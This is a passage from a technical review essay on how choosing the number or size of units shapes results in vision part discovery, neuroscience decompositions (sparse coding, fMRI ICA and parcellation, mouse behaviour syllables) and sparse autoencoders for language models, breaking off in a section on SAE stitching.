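where N is the number of positions and ∇a_k(u) is the rate at which the share of part k changes around u. When every position belongs entirely to one part, this is proportional to the total length of the parts' boundaries.

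Cutting our strip in two now adds a boundary as long as the strip is wide, counted once for each part, with no offsetting reduction in the loss however long the strip is. A cut adds least to the loss where the object is narrow, such as at a neck. The researchers say they assume nothing about the shape or size of parts, which is nearly right, though the loss still favours short boundaries. The loss also allows a part to consist of several separate pieces.

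An earlier method, PDiscoNet, uses a concentration loss instead of total variation. Both methods train on the class of each image, such as the bird's species, but not on part labels. When both used DINOv2 features, the method with total variation reached an NMI of 73.4 on CUB at K = 16, against 68.6 for PDiscoNet, and 46.3 on PartImageNet at K = 50, against 29.5. The gap was largest on photographs of flowers, which have no part labels. There, the discovered parts together overlapped with the true outline of the flower by 74 per cent at K = 2, against 5 per cent for PDiscoNet. The two methods differ in a few other respects, so the choice of loss may not explain the whole gap.

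The advantage disappeared when Aniraj and colleagues switched to an older kind of network trained on labelled images. With its features, PDiscoNet scored an NMI of 56.9 on CUB at K = 16, and their method scored 35.6. On flowers, their training collapsed, and the network identified the species only 5 to 8 per cent of the time. They concluded that a strict assumption about shape is necessary with such features but can be relaxed with DINOv2's. DINOv2 already groups the pixels of a wing fairly well, so the method relies less on the loss to group them.

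Xia, Wu and colleagues also used total variation, in a network that hides 90 per cent of an image and restores it using part descriptions. On PartImageNet with K = 50, removing total variation cut NMI from 55.1 to 14.4. Replacing both total variation and a companion term that sharpens boundaries with the concentration loss gave an NMI of only 17.3.

### What changes with the number of parts

Aniraj and colleagues also varied K. With K = 2, their method divided flowers into the calyx (the green base) and the corolla (the petals). Larger values mostly subdivided these parts. On birds, K = 4 put the beak and the legs in one part, which a concentration loss would have penalized, while K = 16 separated several regions of the wing. On PartImageNet, raising K from 8 to 50 hardly changed the number of parts that the network used for any one kind of object. K there is a limit shared by very different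 objects, so a snake does not need more parts when K increases.

The network that supplies the features can also limit the effect of the analyst's choice. Xia, Huang and colleagues found that their method did not divide a face into eight parts when it used features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. It used some of the parts for hair and neck instead. A version trained from scratch divided the face easily. They attribute the difference to DINO's training on ImageNet, where a face usually appears as part of a person rather than as a separate object, but they did not test this by changing the training data. If they are right, some of the granularity comes from the network and its training data, as someone looking for the model's own concepts would hope.

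Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved part boundaries and made granularity easier to adjust, but the analyst or user still sets the granularity. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no training. It splits an image into small regions along visible edges, averages the DINOv2 features in each region and runs k-means on the averages. The analyst chooses K and a minimum region size, below which a region merges with its most similar neighbour. The paper also identifies a size assumption in DINOv2, which reads images in square patches. Of the 26,459 patches examined, 21.9 per cent contained pixels from more than one part, and features near part boundaries were more ambiguous.

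The table gives NMI and ARI on CUB. The methods differ in their features and in whether they use species labels or outlines of the birds, so only the comparison of PDiscoNet with Aniraj and colleagues' method comes close to isolating the effect of the assumption about size.

| Method | Main assumption about size or shape | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | None explicit | 43.5 / 19.6 | 51.5 / 28.3 | – |
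| Xia, Huang and colleagues | Compact, with a minimum area | 45.2 / 19.4 | 52.4 / 26.4 | 53.5 / 34.0 |
| PDiscoNet with DINOv2 | Compact | 52.6 / 26.7 | 65.0 / 37.9 | 68.6 / 43.4 |
| Aniraj and colleagues | Short boundaries | 58.1 / 25.1 | 69.9 / 43.5 | 73.4 / 55.8 |
| Xia, Wu and colleagues | Short boundaries, present in each group | 58.9 / 33.7 | 68.2 / 45.9 | 79.0 / 66.6 |
| Rawlekar and colleagues | Minimum region size | 53.9 / 23.0 | 61.8 / 37.9 | 65.5 / 46.0 |

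*UnSAMv2* (2025) goes furthest in letting the user decide. It starts from the question "What is an object?" and presents a model that lets the user answer it with a continuous granularity setting. The model outlines fine parts at low values and merges them into whole objects at high ones.

### Human labels as a standard

Every method in the table scores best at K = 16, or at the largest K with a result. The annotators of CUB marked 15 points on each bird, and methods that produce about as many parts as there are labels have an advantage, so we can't conclude from these scores that birds have about 16 parts. NMI and ARI don't require K to equal the number of labels, which is partly why Choudhury and colleagues recommend them, but both scores still depend on K.

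Suppose annotators divide an object into four equal parts, and a method finds the same boundaries but also cuts each part in half. The method has made no identifiable error, but its NMI, normalised by the average of the two entropies, is 80 and its ARI is 60. Both scores are symmetric, so they would be the same if the annotators had used the eight parts and the method had found the four. The method loses 20 or 40 points entirely because it and the annotators follow different conventions about how finely to divide the object.

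Aniraj and colleagues ran their method at five values of K on a larger version of PartImageNet, which has 41 kinds of labelled part. NMI peaked at K = 41 (44.9), while ARI peaked at K = 25 (64.6). An analyst using the labels to choose K would therefore have to choose a score first.

One loss used by Xia, Wu and colleagues requires the features within each part to be very similar, which makes the parts finer. Removing it raised NMI with the PartImageNet labels from 33.5 to 55.7 at K = 8, and from 55.1 to 56.4 at K = 50. At K = 50 it also cut the average number of parts per image from 9.3 to 3.9. The version without the loss is better by the usual standard of agreement with the labels, but they rejected it because its parts were too coarse and sometimes covered the whole object.

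They may well have been right, but the labels did not justify the decision. PartImageNet's annotators gave each kind of object between two and five parts, so an average of 3.9 is close to their convention and 9.3 is well above it. Coarse results can also score well when the background is included. If half of an image is background and the object has four equal labelled parts, outlining the object as a single unit gives an ARI of about 63 without finding any parts.

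Different tasks suit different granularities. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (2026) reports on a model that divides whole scenes into a fixed number of units. Raising that number from 7 to 35 lowered both of the model's scores for finding objects, one of them from 36.7 to 19.9. But in a related model with separate units for objects and parts, the 28 part units led to more accurate answers to questions about images (48.3 per cent) than the 7 object units (45.9 per cent).

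### Ruling out bad parts

Labels can still expose divisions that fit no reasonable convention, such as the near-empty parts that Xia, Huang and colleagues got without their area loss. In the four-part example, if each discovered part were split equally between two labelled parts, and each labelled part between two discovered ones, NMI would fall to 50 and ARI to 33. Random assignment would bring both to about zero. A score of 2 is a failure at any granularity, but a score of 60 is harder to interpret because it could come from a good division at another level or a mediocre one at the same level.

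The choice of annotation matters even for this modest purpose. Researchers used to judge parts by how well their centres predicted the marked points on a bird. Choudhury and colleagues showed that the true position of the throat alone gave an average error of 12.1 per cent on CUB, while SCOPS, with four parts, had an error of 12.6 per cent. A method that found one good part and three random ones could therefore have scored better than SCOPS.

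Downstream accuracy, meaning success at a later task such as naming the species, seems not to depend on human conventions about parts. It exposes some failures, including the training collapse on flowers, but is little help in judging granularity. Aniraj and colleagues' model reached 89.1, 88.8 and 88.7 per cent accuracy on CUB with 4, 8 and 16 parts. Accuracy can also be high when the parts are bad. PDiscoNet with DINOv2 classified 97.4 per cent of the flowers correctly at K = 8, although its parts overlapped with the flowers' outlines by only 13 per cent.

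Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, explain how this can happen. In a vision transformer such as DINOv2, every patch exchanges information with every other patch, so the features at the location of a wing also carry information about the rest of the bird. When they restricted the network to one part's patches at a time, the accuracy of PDiscoFormer on CUB fell by 33 percentage points, and retraining recovered only some of the loss. When they painted over a part with the image's average colour, existing models still assigned the part 75 to 95 per cent of its original evidence.

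Their own classifier processes each part in isolation and is more accurate on average than the earlier part-based classifiers they tested. Processing parts in isolation makes accuracy a stricter check, since a part has to be informative by itself. They still fixed the granularity in advance, at 6 coarse parts and 16 finer ones, and added a loss that keeps any single finer part from taking over the coarse part that contains it.

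## What do neuroscientists find when they change the number or size of units?

Neuroscientists use decomposition methods on photographs, speech, brain scans and videos of animals, and they too have to choose the number or size of the units. But they can often check the results against physical measurements, which are a better test than human labels. For example, they can check whether a unit learned from photographs resembles a cell in a monkey's visual cortex, or whether the boundary between two learned movements coincides with a jolt in an accelerometer on the animal's head.

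### Edges, blobs and gratings

Many cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to an edge at one position and angle. The pattern that best drives a cell is its receptive field. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field found that sparse coding, a form of dictionary learning, produces units with similar receptive fields when trained on photographs of natural scenes, although its objective includes no term for edges. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined overcomplete dictionaries. Their units overlap, so whether one becomes active depends on which others are available to describe the same image patch.

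Those early dictionaries were only about twice overcomplete. In 2009, Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland tried much larger ones in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*. They cut about a million patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 50 photographs. Preprocessing left roughly 100 independent dimensions per patch, so a dictionary of 100 units was complete but not overcomplete. Its units were short edges that typically responded to a range of angles about 40 degrees wide.

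They then trained nine larger dictionaries, with 2.5, 5 or 10 times as many units as dimensions and with 10, 5 or 1 per cent of the units active on average. As the dictionaries grew larger or sparser, the single family of edges split up. The largest and sparsest dictionary, with 1,024 units and about ten active at once, had three families: long ridges, round blobs and gratings (patches of repeated stripes).

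Olshausen and colleagues think it plausible that the blobs describe corners, junctions and the ends of lines, while the ridges describe long contours. The blobs do not subdivide the edges. A blob that overlaps a contour stays inactive if a ridge describes the contour better. The conditions that activate a blob therefore depend on whether the dictionary also contains ridges, which depends on the settings.

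The nine dictionaries did not describe the images equally well. The signal had about 500 times the power of the error in the most faithful dictionary, but only about twice the power in the least faithful. Some of the change in the units might therefore come from describing the images more crudely. But Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, again found new kinds of unit as overcompleteness approached ten, and with these units the dictionaries needed less total activity to describe images with the same fidelity. The new units improved the removal of noise from images only modestly.

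### Do the units match recorded cells?

In *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries with four sparsity penalties, including the L1 norm and CEL0, which approximately counts the active units. They measured how elongated each unit was and compared the results with receptive-field components from macaque cells, 119 from V1 and 171 from V2, the next visual area.

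With 500 units and equal reconstruction error, CEL0 used fewer active units than L1 and learned a wider variety of shapes. When the researchers made L1 as sparse as CEL0, its units became just as varied, although its error roughly tripled. Making CEL0 as dense as L1 removed most of its variety. The difference in shapes therefore came mostly from the level of sparsity rather than the choice of penalty.

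No single setting reproduced everything in the recordings. Most of the recorded fields were round or slightly elongated, which matched the less sparse dictionaries best. A few were round spots with a contrasting surround, and the researchers found units like these in the sparser dictionaries but not in the original L1 one.

The models matched the recordings less well on the range of angles to which each cell responds. Macaque V1 cells are spread fairly evenly from sharply tuned to broadly tuned, whereas every model produced a distinct peak. Increasing the number of units from 500 to 2,000 moved the peak towards broad tuning but did not flatten it to match the recordings. Rentzeperis and colleagues suggest that V1 contains several pools of cells, each with a different degree of overcompleteness and each encoding the whole scene. They may be right, and they cite evidence that V1 does divide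 into pools. But a theory that allows several dictionary sizes at once can fit a wide range of recordings, so matching the recordings is weaker evidence for any one size.

The number of cells in V1 does not determine how large a dictionary should be, because many cells may respond to nearly the same pattern. About 30 input cells feed a small block of V1 that contains some 3,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory cells. By cell count, V1 is therefore more than 100 times overcomplete, while the largest dictionaries in the study were about 20 times overcomplete.

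Reconstruction error did not distinguish between the dictionaries either. When the researchers ran each of the four coding methods with the dictionaries that the others had learned, its error and sparsity hardly changed. Dictionaries with visibly different units worked about equally well, which makes it hard to identify the right units from good reconstruction alone.

Studies comparing models with cells disagree about sparsity. An earlier study by Rehn and Sommer found that a model with a soft penalty similar to L1 matched V1 poorly and that stronger sparsity improved the match. Rentzeperis and colleagues speculate that their results may differ because they tried a wider range of sparsity levels for each penalty. If so, the earlier study may have tested the soft penalty at an unsuitable level.

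### Speech

Sounds have no visual edges, so speech is a way to test whether larger dictionaries also bring new kinds of unit outside vision. For *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus*, Carlson, Ming and DeWeese (2012) used spectrograms, which chart a sound's power at each frequency over time. They cut recordings in about 30 languages into 216-millisecond segments, reduced each segment to 200 dimensions, and trained dictionaries of 100, 200, 400 and 800 units.

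Some units in the half-complete dictionary responded to a stack of harmonics, as in a sung vowel, some to the onset of a sound, and others to a small checkerboard of loud and quiet areas. These kinds also appeared in the larger dictionaries, and the fourfold dictionary added others, such as a stack of harmonics followed by its own negative, and checkerboards that continued for many cycles. Carlson and colleagues point out that with an infinite dictionary, each unit could represent one specific sound perfectly while all the others stayed inactive.

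The form of the input mattered as much as the size of the dictionary. When the researchers replaced the spectrogram with a closer model of the inner ear, the half-complete dictionary contained little except smooth single frequencies and plain harmonic stacks. L0 and L1 penalties produced similar kinds of units. This is consistent with the result from V1, where the level of sparsity mattered much more than the type of penalty.

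Carlson and colleagues compared their units with cells from the inferior colliculus, a midbrain centre for hearing, and from the auditory thalamus and cortex. They placed pictures of units beside pictures of receptive fields from gerbils, cats, rats and bats and judged the similarity by eye. Several pairs look alike, including the checkerboards, which no earlier theory had predicted. But with hundreds of units and recordings from several species and brain areas, some resemblances are likely to occur by chance. The researchers reply that they never fitted the model to any cell and chose among only about eight configurations, while the space of possible receptive fields is enormous. Their reply is a good reason to take the resemblance seriously, but it does not show that a particular dictionary size is correct.

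Some well-defined kinds of unit had no known counterpart in the auditory system. Carlson and colleagues treat these as predictions, and suggest that experimenters may have missed such cells by testing each cell mainly around the frequency it responds to most strongly. This is a sensible research strategy, but it means that a match with a known cell type counts in favour of the larger dictionary, while the lack of a match does not yet count against it.

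They also report that units from the fourfold spectrogram dictionary trade precision in time against precision in frequency, as cells in the inferior colliculus do. The half-complete dictionary based on the inner-ear model lacks this trade-off. But the dictionaries differ in both size and input, so the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible.

### Networks that appear and disappear

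Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. Independent component analysis (ICA) describes each scan as a weighted sum of K maps and makes the maps as statistically independent as it can. Neuroscientists interpret many of these maps as brain networks. The analyst chooses K, which neuroscientists call the model order.

Wylie, Kronberg and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, ran ICA on scans of 1,084 people at rest, using every K from 2 to 10 and then every multiple of 10 up to 300. They identified the maps at low K by correlating them with templates of well-known networks.

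| K | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 | One map combines vision with attention; the other combines executive control with parts of the default network, which is active at rest |
| 4 | The somatomotor network, which handles touch and movement, appears |
| 5 | A map of central vision appears and overlaps the existing visual network |
| 8 | The control network gives way to a right-sided version, with no left-sided partner |
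| 9 | The left-sided control network appears, and the old visual network now covers mainly peripheral vision |
| 10 | The somatomotor network divides into face and body |

Some of these changes are ordinary subdivisions, but others are not. The somatomotor network appeared without splitting off from another network. No map resembled it at K = 2 or 3, but one at K = 4 had a correlation of 0.56 with its template, while the other networks stayed much the same. The left-sided control network was part of a larger map at K = 7, missing at K = 8, and a separate map at K = 9.

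ICA can behave like this because its maps do not come in a fixed order. Wylie and colleagues first reduced the data to K principal components, then searched for K independent maps within that smaller space. Adding a dimension enlarges the space, so every map can change. If the data contain more than K independent sources, the method has to merge some of them or leave some out.

Wylie and colleagues recovered the missing somatomotor network by keeping K at 2, subtracting the most stable map from the data and running the analysis again. After three rounds, they obtained a map that had a correlation of 0.51 with the somatomotor template. The network's absence from the original two maps therefore did not mean that the resting brain lacks it. When the researchers kept 30 principal components but still asked for only two maps, they got an unrelated pair centred outside the grey matter, so a preliminary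 setting that few readers would notice can change the units completely.

Stability does little to narrow the choice of K. The researchers repeated the analysis on 50 random resamples of the participants and scored each map's reproducibility on a scale where 1 is perfect. The median score was above 0.95 at K = 2 and at every tested value from 10 to 300. Almost any K seems to be stable when there is plenty of data, as in the theorem about k-means that von Luxburg describes.

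A few maps were unstable, with scores as low as 0.66 at K = 30. Some of these may be networks close to splitting, so some resamples produce the whole network and others produce its parts. When the researchers averaged each map's score with those of its closest counterparts at neighbouring values of K, the lowest scores rose, but not all became high.

Rejecting bad units is easier than choosing a granularity, as with the parts of birds. At K = 30 one map lay largely in white matter, and at K = 50 another lay in the fluid around the brain. Other maps consisted of spikes rarely more than three voxels wide, stretched along the direction in which the scanner takes its slices. Researchers can reject these maps at any K because they know where grey matter is and how a scanner works. Wylie and colleagues conclude that no K is inherently better than another once the artefacts are gone, although they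 note that the maps at K = 20, a popular choice, include all the major networks or their known subdivisions, and none are unstable.

Ray, McKay and colleagues (2013), in *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks*, tried to choose the number of components, K, using information about what people were doing. They took the locations of brain activity reported in 8,637 experiments and ran ICA with 20 to 200 components in steps of ten. For each K, they measured how strongly each component was associated with 125 labels for tasks and mental processes. They then arranged the labels in a tree that placed labels with similar patterns across the components close together, and calculated how well the tree preserved the similarities between those patterns.

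The scores were highest at 20 components (0.512) and 70 (0.520), against an average of 0.473. The group's earlier work had used the same two numbers. The peaks are about two standard deviations above the average, but the highest of 19 random draws from a bell curve would typically be about 1.8 standard deviations above it, so the evidence for these two scales is fairly weak. Using the score also requires assuming that a good set of components sorts mental tasks into a tidy tree, and nobody has shown that the brain organizes them this way.

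Ray and colleagues also found that the average volume of a component fell smoothly as K rose. ICA has no explicit setting for component size, but changing the number of components has much the same effect.

### Fitting parcels to a gradient

A parcellation assigns every voxel to exactly one region, as k-means assigns every point to one cluster. Thirion, Varoquaux and colleagues (2014), in *Which fMRI clustering gives good brain parcellations?*, compared three clustering methods on scans of 128 people doing simple tasks. They divided about 57,000 voxels into between 10 and 10,000 parcels. The fit was best with 3,000 to 7,000 parcels of roughly 8 to 19 voxels each. Penalising extra parcels or testing on new people gave the same range.

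Thirion and colleagues warn against reading this as the number of regions in the brain. Their model treats activity as constant within a parcel, apart from noise and differences between people, but a real region can contain gradients. V1 is one region by most accounts, yet neighbouring points in it respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. The model has to divide V1 into several parcels to follow such a gradient, so those parcels are not evidence that V1 is several regions.

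A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose that activity rises steadily by an amount R across a row of n voxels and that each measurement has noise of variance σ². If we cut the row into K equal parcels and use the average of each, the squared error per voxel has two parts:

R²/(12K²) + σ²K/n.

The first part comes from ignoring the slope within each parcel and shrinks as K grows. The second comes from averaging fewer voxels per parcel and grows with K. The total is lowest when K³ = nR²/(6σ²). If R equals σ and there are 6,000 voxels, the best number of parcels is 10. With eight times as many voxels, it is 20. The row contains one smooth gradient in both cases, so the best number depends on the amount of data and the steepness of the gradient and is not a count of anything in the brain.

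A shared parcellation may also need extra parcels along a region's edges if that region lies in slightly different places in different people's brains. Thirion and colleagues could not tell how much of the high number of parcels came from these differences between people and how much from the brain itself.

The best number of parcels was very different when judged by reproducibility. Parcellations of resampled groups agreed best at about 200 parcels, and at 200 to 500 in a second dataset of 67 people. Thirion and colleagues think there is probably "a relevant level of description" near 200. But parcellations can be reproducible without reflecting brain activity well. Spectral clustering, the most reproducible method, mostly drew geometric blocks, and it sometimes fitted brain activity worse than a division that used only voxel positions. Agreement also rose again above about 4,000 parcels,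 because very small parcels reflect which voxels are neighbours.

Measures of fit are similarly biased towards units of even size. An anatomical atlas with 158 regions fitted the activity worse than 158 blocks drawn without using activity data. The blocks were all about the same size and so sampled the brain evenly, while some anatomical regions were very large.

The researchers also made artificial data in which the correct number of regions was five. They simulated ten people, shifted the regions slightly from person to person and blurred the result. One criterion for fit generally gave too many regions, and reproducibility gave too few. So even when a true number exists, the usual criteria can miss it on data that resemble brain scans.

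### One atlas with three levels

The best number of regions also depends on whether the map describes a group or an individual. Nettekoven, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical atlas of the human cerebellum for functional precision mapping*, combined seven sets of scans in which 111 people performed tasks. They made maps with 10, 20, 34, 40 and 68 regions and tested them on datasets they had left out. A good boundary should separate voxels that behave differently, so they compared pairs of voxels within a region with pairs the same distance apart on opposite sides of a boundary.

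A single map for the whole group did best with 20 regions. Maps adjusted to each person with some of that person's own data kept improving up to 68, the largest number tested. This is probably because fine boundaries lie in different places in different people, so a shared map misplaces many of them. Nettekoven and colleagues describe the group map's advantage at 20 regions over 68 as not significant, but they report a p-value of 0.0063, which would ordinarily count as significant. The individual maps' improvement from 40 to 68 regions was much clearer.

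The individual maps suggest that the cerebellum has finer divisions, which averaging hides in the group map. One might have concluded from the group map alone that it has about 20 regions. The scores were still rising at 68, so these results set no upper limit on the number of regions.

The tasks people did in the scanner also affected the parcellation. In *A hierarchical Bayesian brain parcellation framework for fusion of functional imaging datasets*, which describes the method behind the atlas, Zhi, Shahshahani and colleagues (2025) warn that a parcellation from one dataset will favour the kind of information that dataset contains. Nettekoven and colleagues report that a dataset of movements of single body parts produced a good map of the body and a fragmented map of the cognitive regions, while a dataset of demanding mental tasks did the reverse. Asking for the same number of regions did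 not ensure that the method put them in the same places.

The researchers built the final atlas from the map with 68 regions, 34 on each side. They merged regions with similar activity into 16 on each side, then grouped these into four broad domains: movement, action, demanding mental tasks, and a combined social, linguistic and spatial domain. Someone studying patients can use the four domains, while someone studying hand and foot movements can use the finer regions, and the domain boundaries are the same in both cases.

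This is a practical answer to the problem of choosing one number. But the levels nest because the researchers, for the user's convenience, built the coarse ones by merging the fine ones. If they had fitted a separate map at each level, the coarse boundaries might not have matched the fine ones. The middle level has 32 regions, while the map that did best for the group had 20. The researchers also made one version of the atlas symmetrical, again for convenience, to make the two sides easier to compare. This reduced its ability to predict individual boundaries by 14 per cent.

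### Syllables of movement

Researchers who study behaviour have to divide it in time as well as sort it into kinds. Motion Sequencing (MoSeq) divides an animal's movement into short recurring pieces called syllables, such as a turn, a pause or a rear (when a mouse stands on its hind legs). *Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to ordinary video, using software that tracks points on the body such as the nose and ears.

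In the model, each syllable has its own rule for how the pose changes from one video frame to the next, and the animal occasionally switches rules. The user sets a parameter called stickiness, and higher values make switches less likely. If the chance of switching at each frame is q, the chance that a syllable lasts longer than n frames is (1 − q)ⁿ. At 30 frames a second, a median duration of 400 milliseconds is 12 frames, which corresponds to a q of about 0.056. For a median of 200 milliseconds, q is about 0.11. The data also influence the timing, because the model switches early if another rule fits the next movement much better.

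Weinreb and colleagues adjusted the stickiness separately for each dataset until the median syllable lasted 400 milliseconds. This tuning is why they report syllables of about 400 milliseconds in recordings from different laboratories, so the agreement is not a discovery about mice. In *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice*, Ritter, Shipley and colleagues (2025) also tuned the stickiness to give a median of ten frames, or 400 milliseconds.

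Changing the timescale changes the units, as flies illustrate. With a short timescale, the model divided fast walking into six phases of the stride, each lasting about 14 milliseconds at the fly's rate of about 12 strides a second. With a longer timescale, it found two phases, which correspond to the alternating steps of the fly's two sets of three legs. With an even longer one, it treated the whole stride as a single unit.

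Weinreb and colleagues chose 400 milliseconds for mice because earlier work with depth cameras had found frequent abrupt changes in mouse movement, a fraction of a second to about a second apart. They confirmed that the tracked points tended to change speed suddenly at the boundaries between syllables. This check is not fully independent, since the syllables come from the same points, so they also attached motion sensors to the heads of some mice. Acceleration and head direction changed sharply when a syllable began.

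The three methods compared with Keypoint-MoSeq produced states that typically lasted 33 to 100 milliseconds, or one to three frames. The sensors showed much weaker changes, or none, at the start of these states. During a single rear, Keypoint-MoSeq usually switched states twice, once on the way up and once on the way down, while B-SOiD, one of the other methods, switched five to ten times. Adjusting the other methods' settings did not remove the problem. But all four methods captured coarse features of movement equally well, so short states are mainly a problem for researchers who care about when an action starts.

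Brain recordings further supported Keypoint-MoSeq's syllables. Dopamine in part of the striatum, a region involved in selecting actions, usually rose as a syllable began. This pattern changed when the researchers aligned the recordings with random moments during each syllable instead of its start. With the other methods, the same substitution made little difference, so the starts they identified were often no more informative than random moments. In earlier work with depth cameras, researchers had also reinforced individual syllables by stimulating dopamine when the mouse performed them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the mouse's brain can treat a syllable as something to repeat.

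When Weinreb and colleagues tracked mice in three dimensions instead of two, the boundaries between syllables stayed in similar places, but the classification became finer. One turning syllable became three, depending on where the mouse held its head, and one rearing syllable became six. So even at a fixed timescale, the number of syllable types depended on what the cameras captured. It also depended on a cut-off, because the researchers discarded any syllable that took up less than 0.5 per cent of the recording.

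### Can outside evidence pick a scale?

The motion sensors and dopamine recordings show that syllables of about 400 milliseconds start at moments that matter to the animal, while the rival methods' states often do not. This addresses the worry that the analyst invents the units, because it shows that some ways of dividing up behaviour are better than others.

But passing such a test does not make 400 milliseconds the only correct scale. Weinreb and colleagues also fitted mouse movements at timescales from about 35 to 300 milliseconds and compared the results with recordings from a breathing sensor. The shorter timescales were best for finding the small nose movements that accompany each sniff. The breathing data therefore support a shorter scale than the dopamine data do, and both breathing and dopamine are real features of the mouse. To show that one scale is uniquely right, a researcher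 would have to find that it passes a suitable test and that the scales above and below it fail, which none of these studies does.

The choice of evidence also depends on an assumption about what the units are for. A neuroscientist who wants to know when the brain starts an action will look for sudden changes, and a method that finds them will do well, but that method may not suit someone studying social behaviour. Ritter and colleagues recorded 20 mice alone and then in pairs, and found that 8 of 32 syllables changed in frequency when another mouse was there. No syllable or sequence of syllables corresponded to a specific social interaction. Perhaps mice have no distinct units of social behaviour, or perhaps the units last longer than 400 milliseconds or involve both animals at once. A model of one mouse's movements at a single timescale can't distinguish these possibilities.

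Keeping several scales at once avoids some of this. A researcher could describe a fly's walking both as a stride and as six phases, without deciding which is fundamental. Keypoint-MoSeq cannot combine scales this way in one model, since each fit has one timescale and does not represent short units as parts of longer ones. The cerebellar atlas can combine them, but only because its regions nest. The brain networks that Wylie and colleagues found would not all fit into such an atlas. At K = 5, the map of central vision overlapped a larger visual network that was still present, and at K = 2 one map covered only part of the default network. A nested atlas would have to leave out one of the overlapping maps or redraw its boundaries.

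## What happens to a sparse autoencoder's concepts when its dictionary grows?

Olshausen and colleagues found new kinds of unit for describing photographs when they used larger dictionaries. When interpretability researchers first enlarged SAEs for language models, they noticed what looked like a simpler change, in which several narrower latents replaced one latent.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on one layer of a small language model, with the same L1 penalty each time. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered much the same text, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this pattern feature splitting.

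One of the three latents responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. This distinction helps predict the next token because the model's tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into a single token, so one digit token never follows another. The digit latent accordingly lowered the predicted probability of digits. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It responded to base64 that encodes ordinary readable text. The researchers had not been looking for this distinction, which is a good reason to think that at least some of the finer latents reflect something in the network.

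Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary had no size limit. On this view, a smaller dictionary would represent the same content with less specific features. If so, finding the correct number of features would matter less than it seems, because a small dictionary would be a usable summary of a large one.

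Some of their results supported this picture. A general latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose made "denominator" and "theorem" more likely as the next word, while a narrower one for machine learning made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, so the narrower latent corresponded to more specific predictions. But the mathematical latents merged as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so they did not form the tree that a simple change of resolution would produce.

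### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle SAE had two and the largest had eleven. The two larger SAEs also had a group of latents for earthquakes, but none of the nearest latents in the smallest SAE seemed related to earthquakes.

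The researchers studied which concepts get a latent of their own. Chemical elements that the training text mentioned often almost always had one, and rare elements did not. Cities, animals and foods followed the same pattern. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly lower than one divided by the number of working latents, meaning those that ever fired. About 2 per cent of latents never fired in the smallest SAE, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The cut-off was therefore a little below one in a million tokens for the smallest SAE, one in 2.7 million for the middle one and one in 12 million for the largest. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion working latents to have an even chance of giving one to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

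The analyst's choice of dictionary size partly determines how common a concept must be before it gets its own latent. The network may have learned concepts that fall below this threshold. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest SAE. The SAE might still reconstruct the others by combining several broad latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

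Claude's training text and the SAE's were very similar, so it is unclear which text's frequencies matter. If the SAE's do, the list of concepts depends on the analyst's choice of text as well as on the size of the dictionary.

### Stitching one SAE into another

A larger dictionary can add both finer versions of old latents and entirely new ones. To separate these effects, Leask and colleagues used their eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

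Their method, SAE stitching, works because an SAE's output is a sum with one term per active latent. A researcher can therefore add the term for one of a larger SAE's latents to the output of a smaller SAE. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably had the information already, and the stitched SAE counts it twice. For example, if an activation contains "blue" at strength 1 and both SAEs have a perfect latent for blue, the stitched SAE reconstructs blue at strength 2.

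Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so for each latent in the larger SAE, Leask and colleagues found the most similar direction in the smaller one. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a latent from the larger SAE novel if its similarity was below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma) and a reconstruction latent if it was above.

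The SAE with 1,536 latents, for instance, had one for the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity of only 0.35 to it and responded to words like "suggest" and "note". Both SAEs made larger errors than usual on text where the "make sure" latent was active, but the smaller SAE's error rose twice as much.

In an earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask give the counts for this pair of SAEs. They added each of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents to the smaller SAE, one at a time.

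| Closest similarity in the smaller SAE | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

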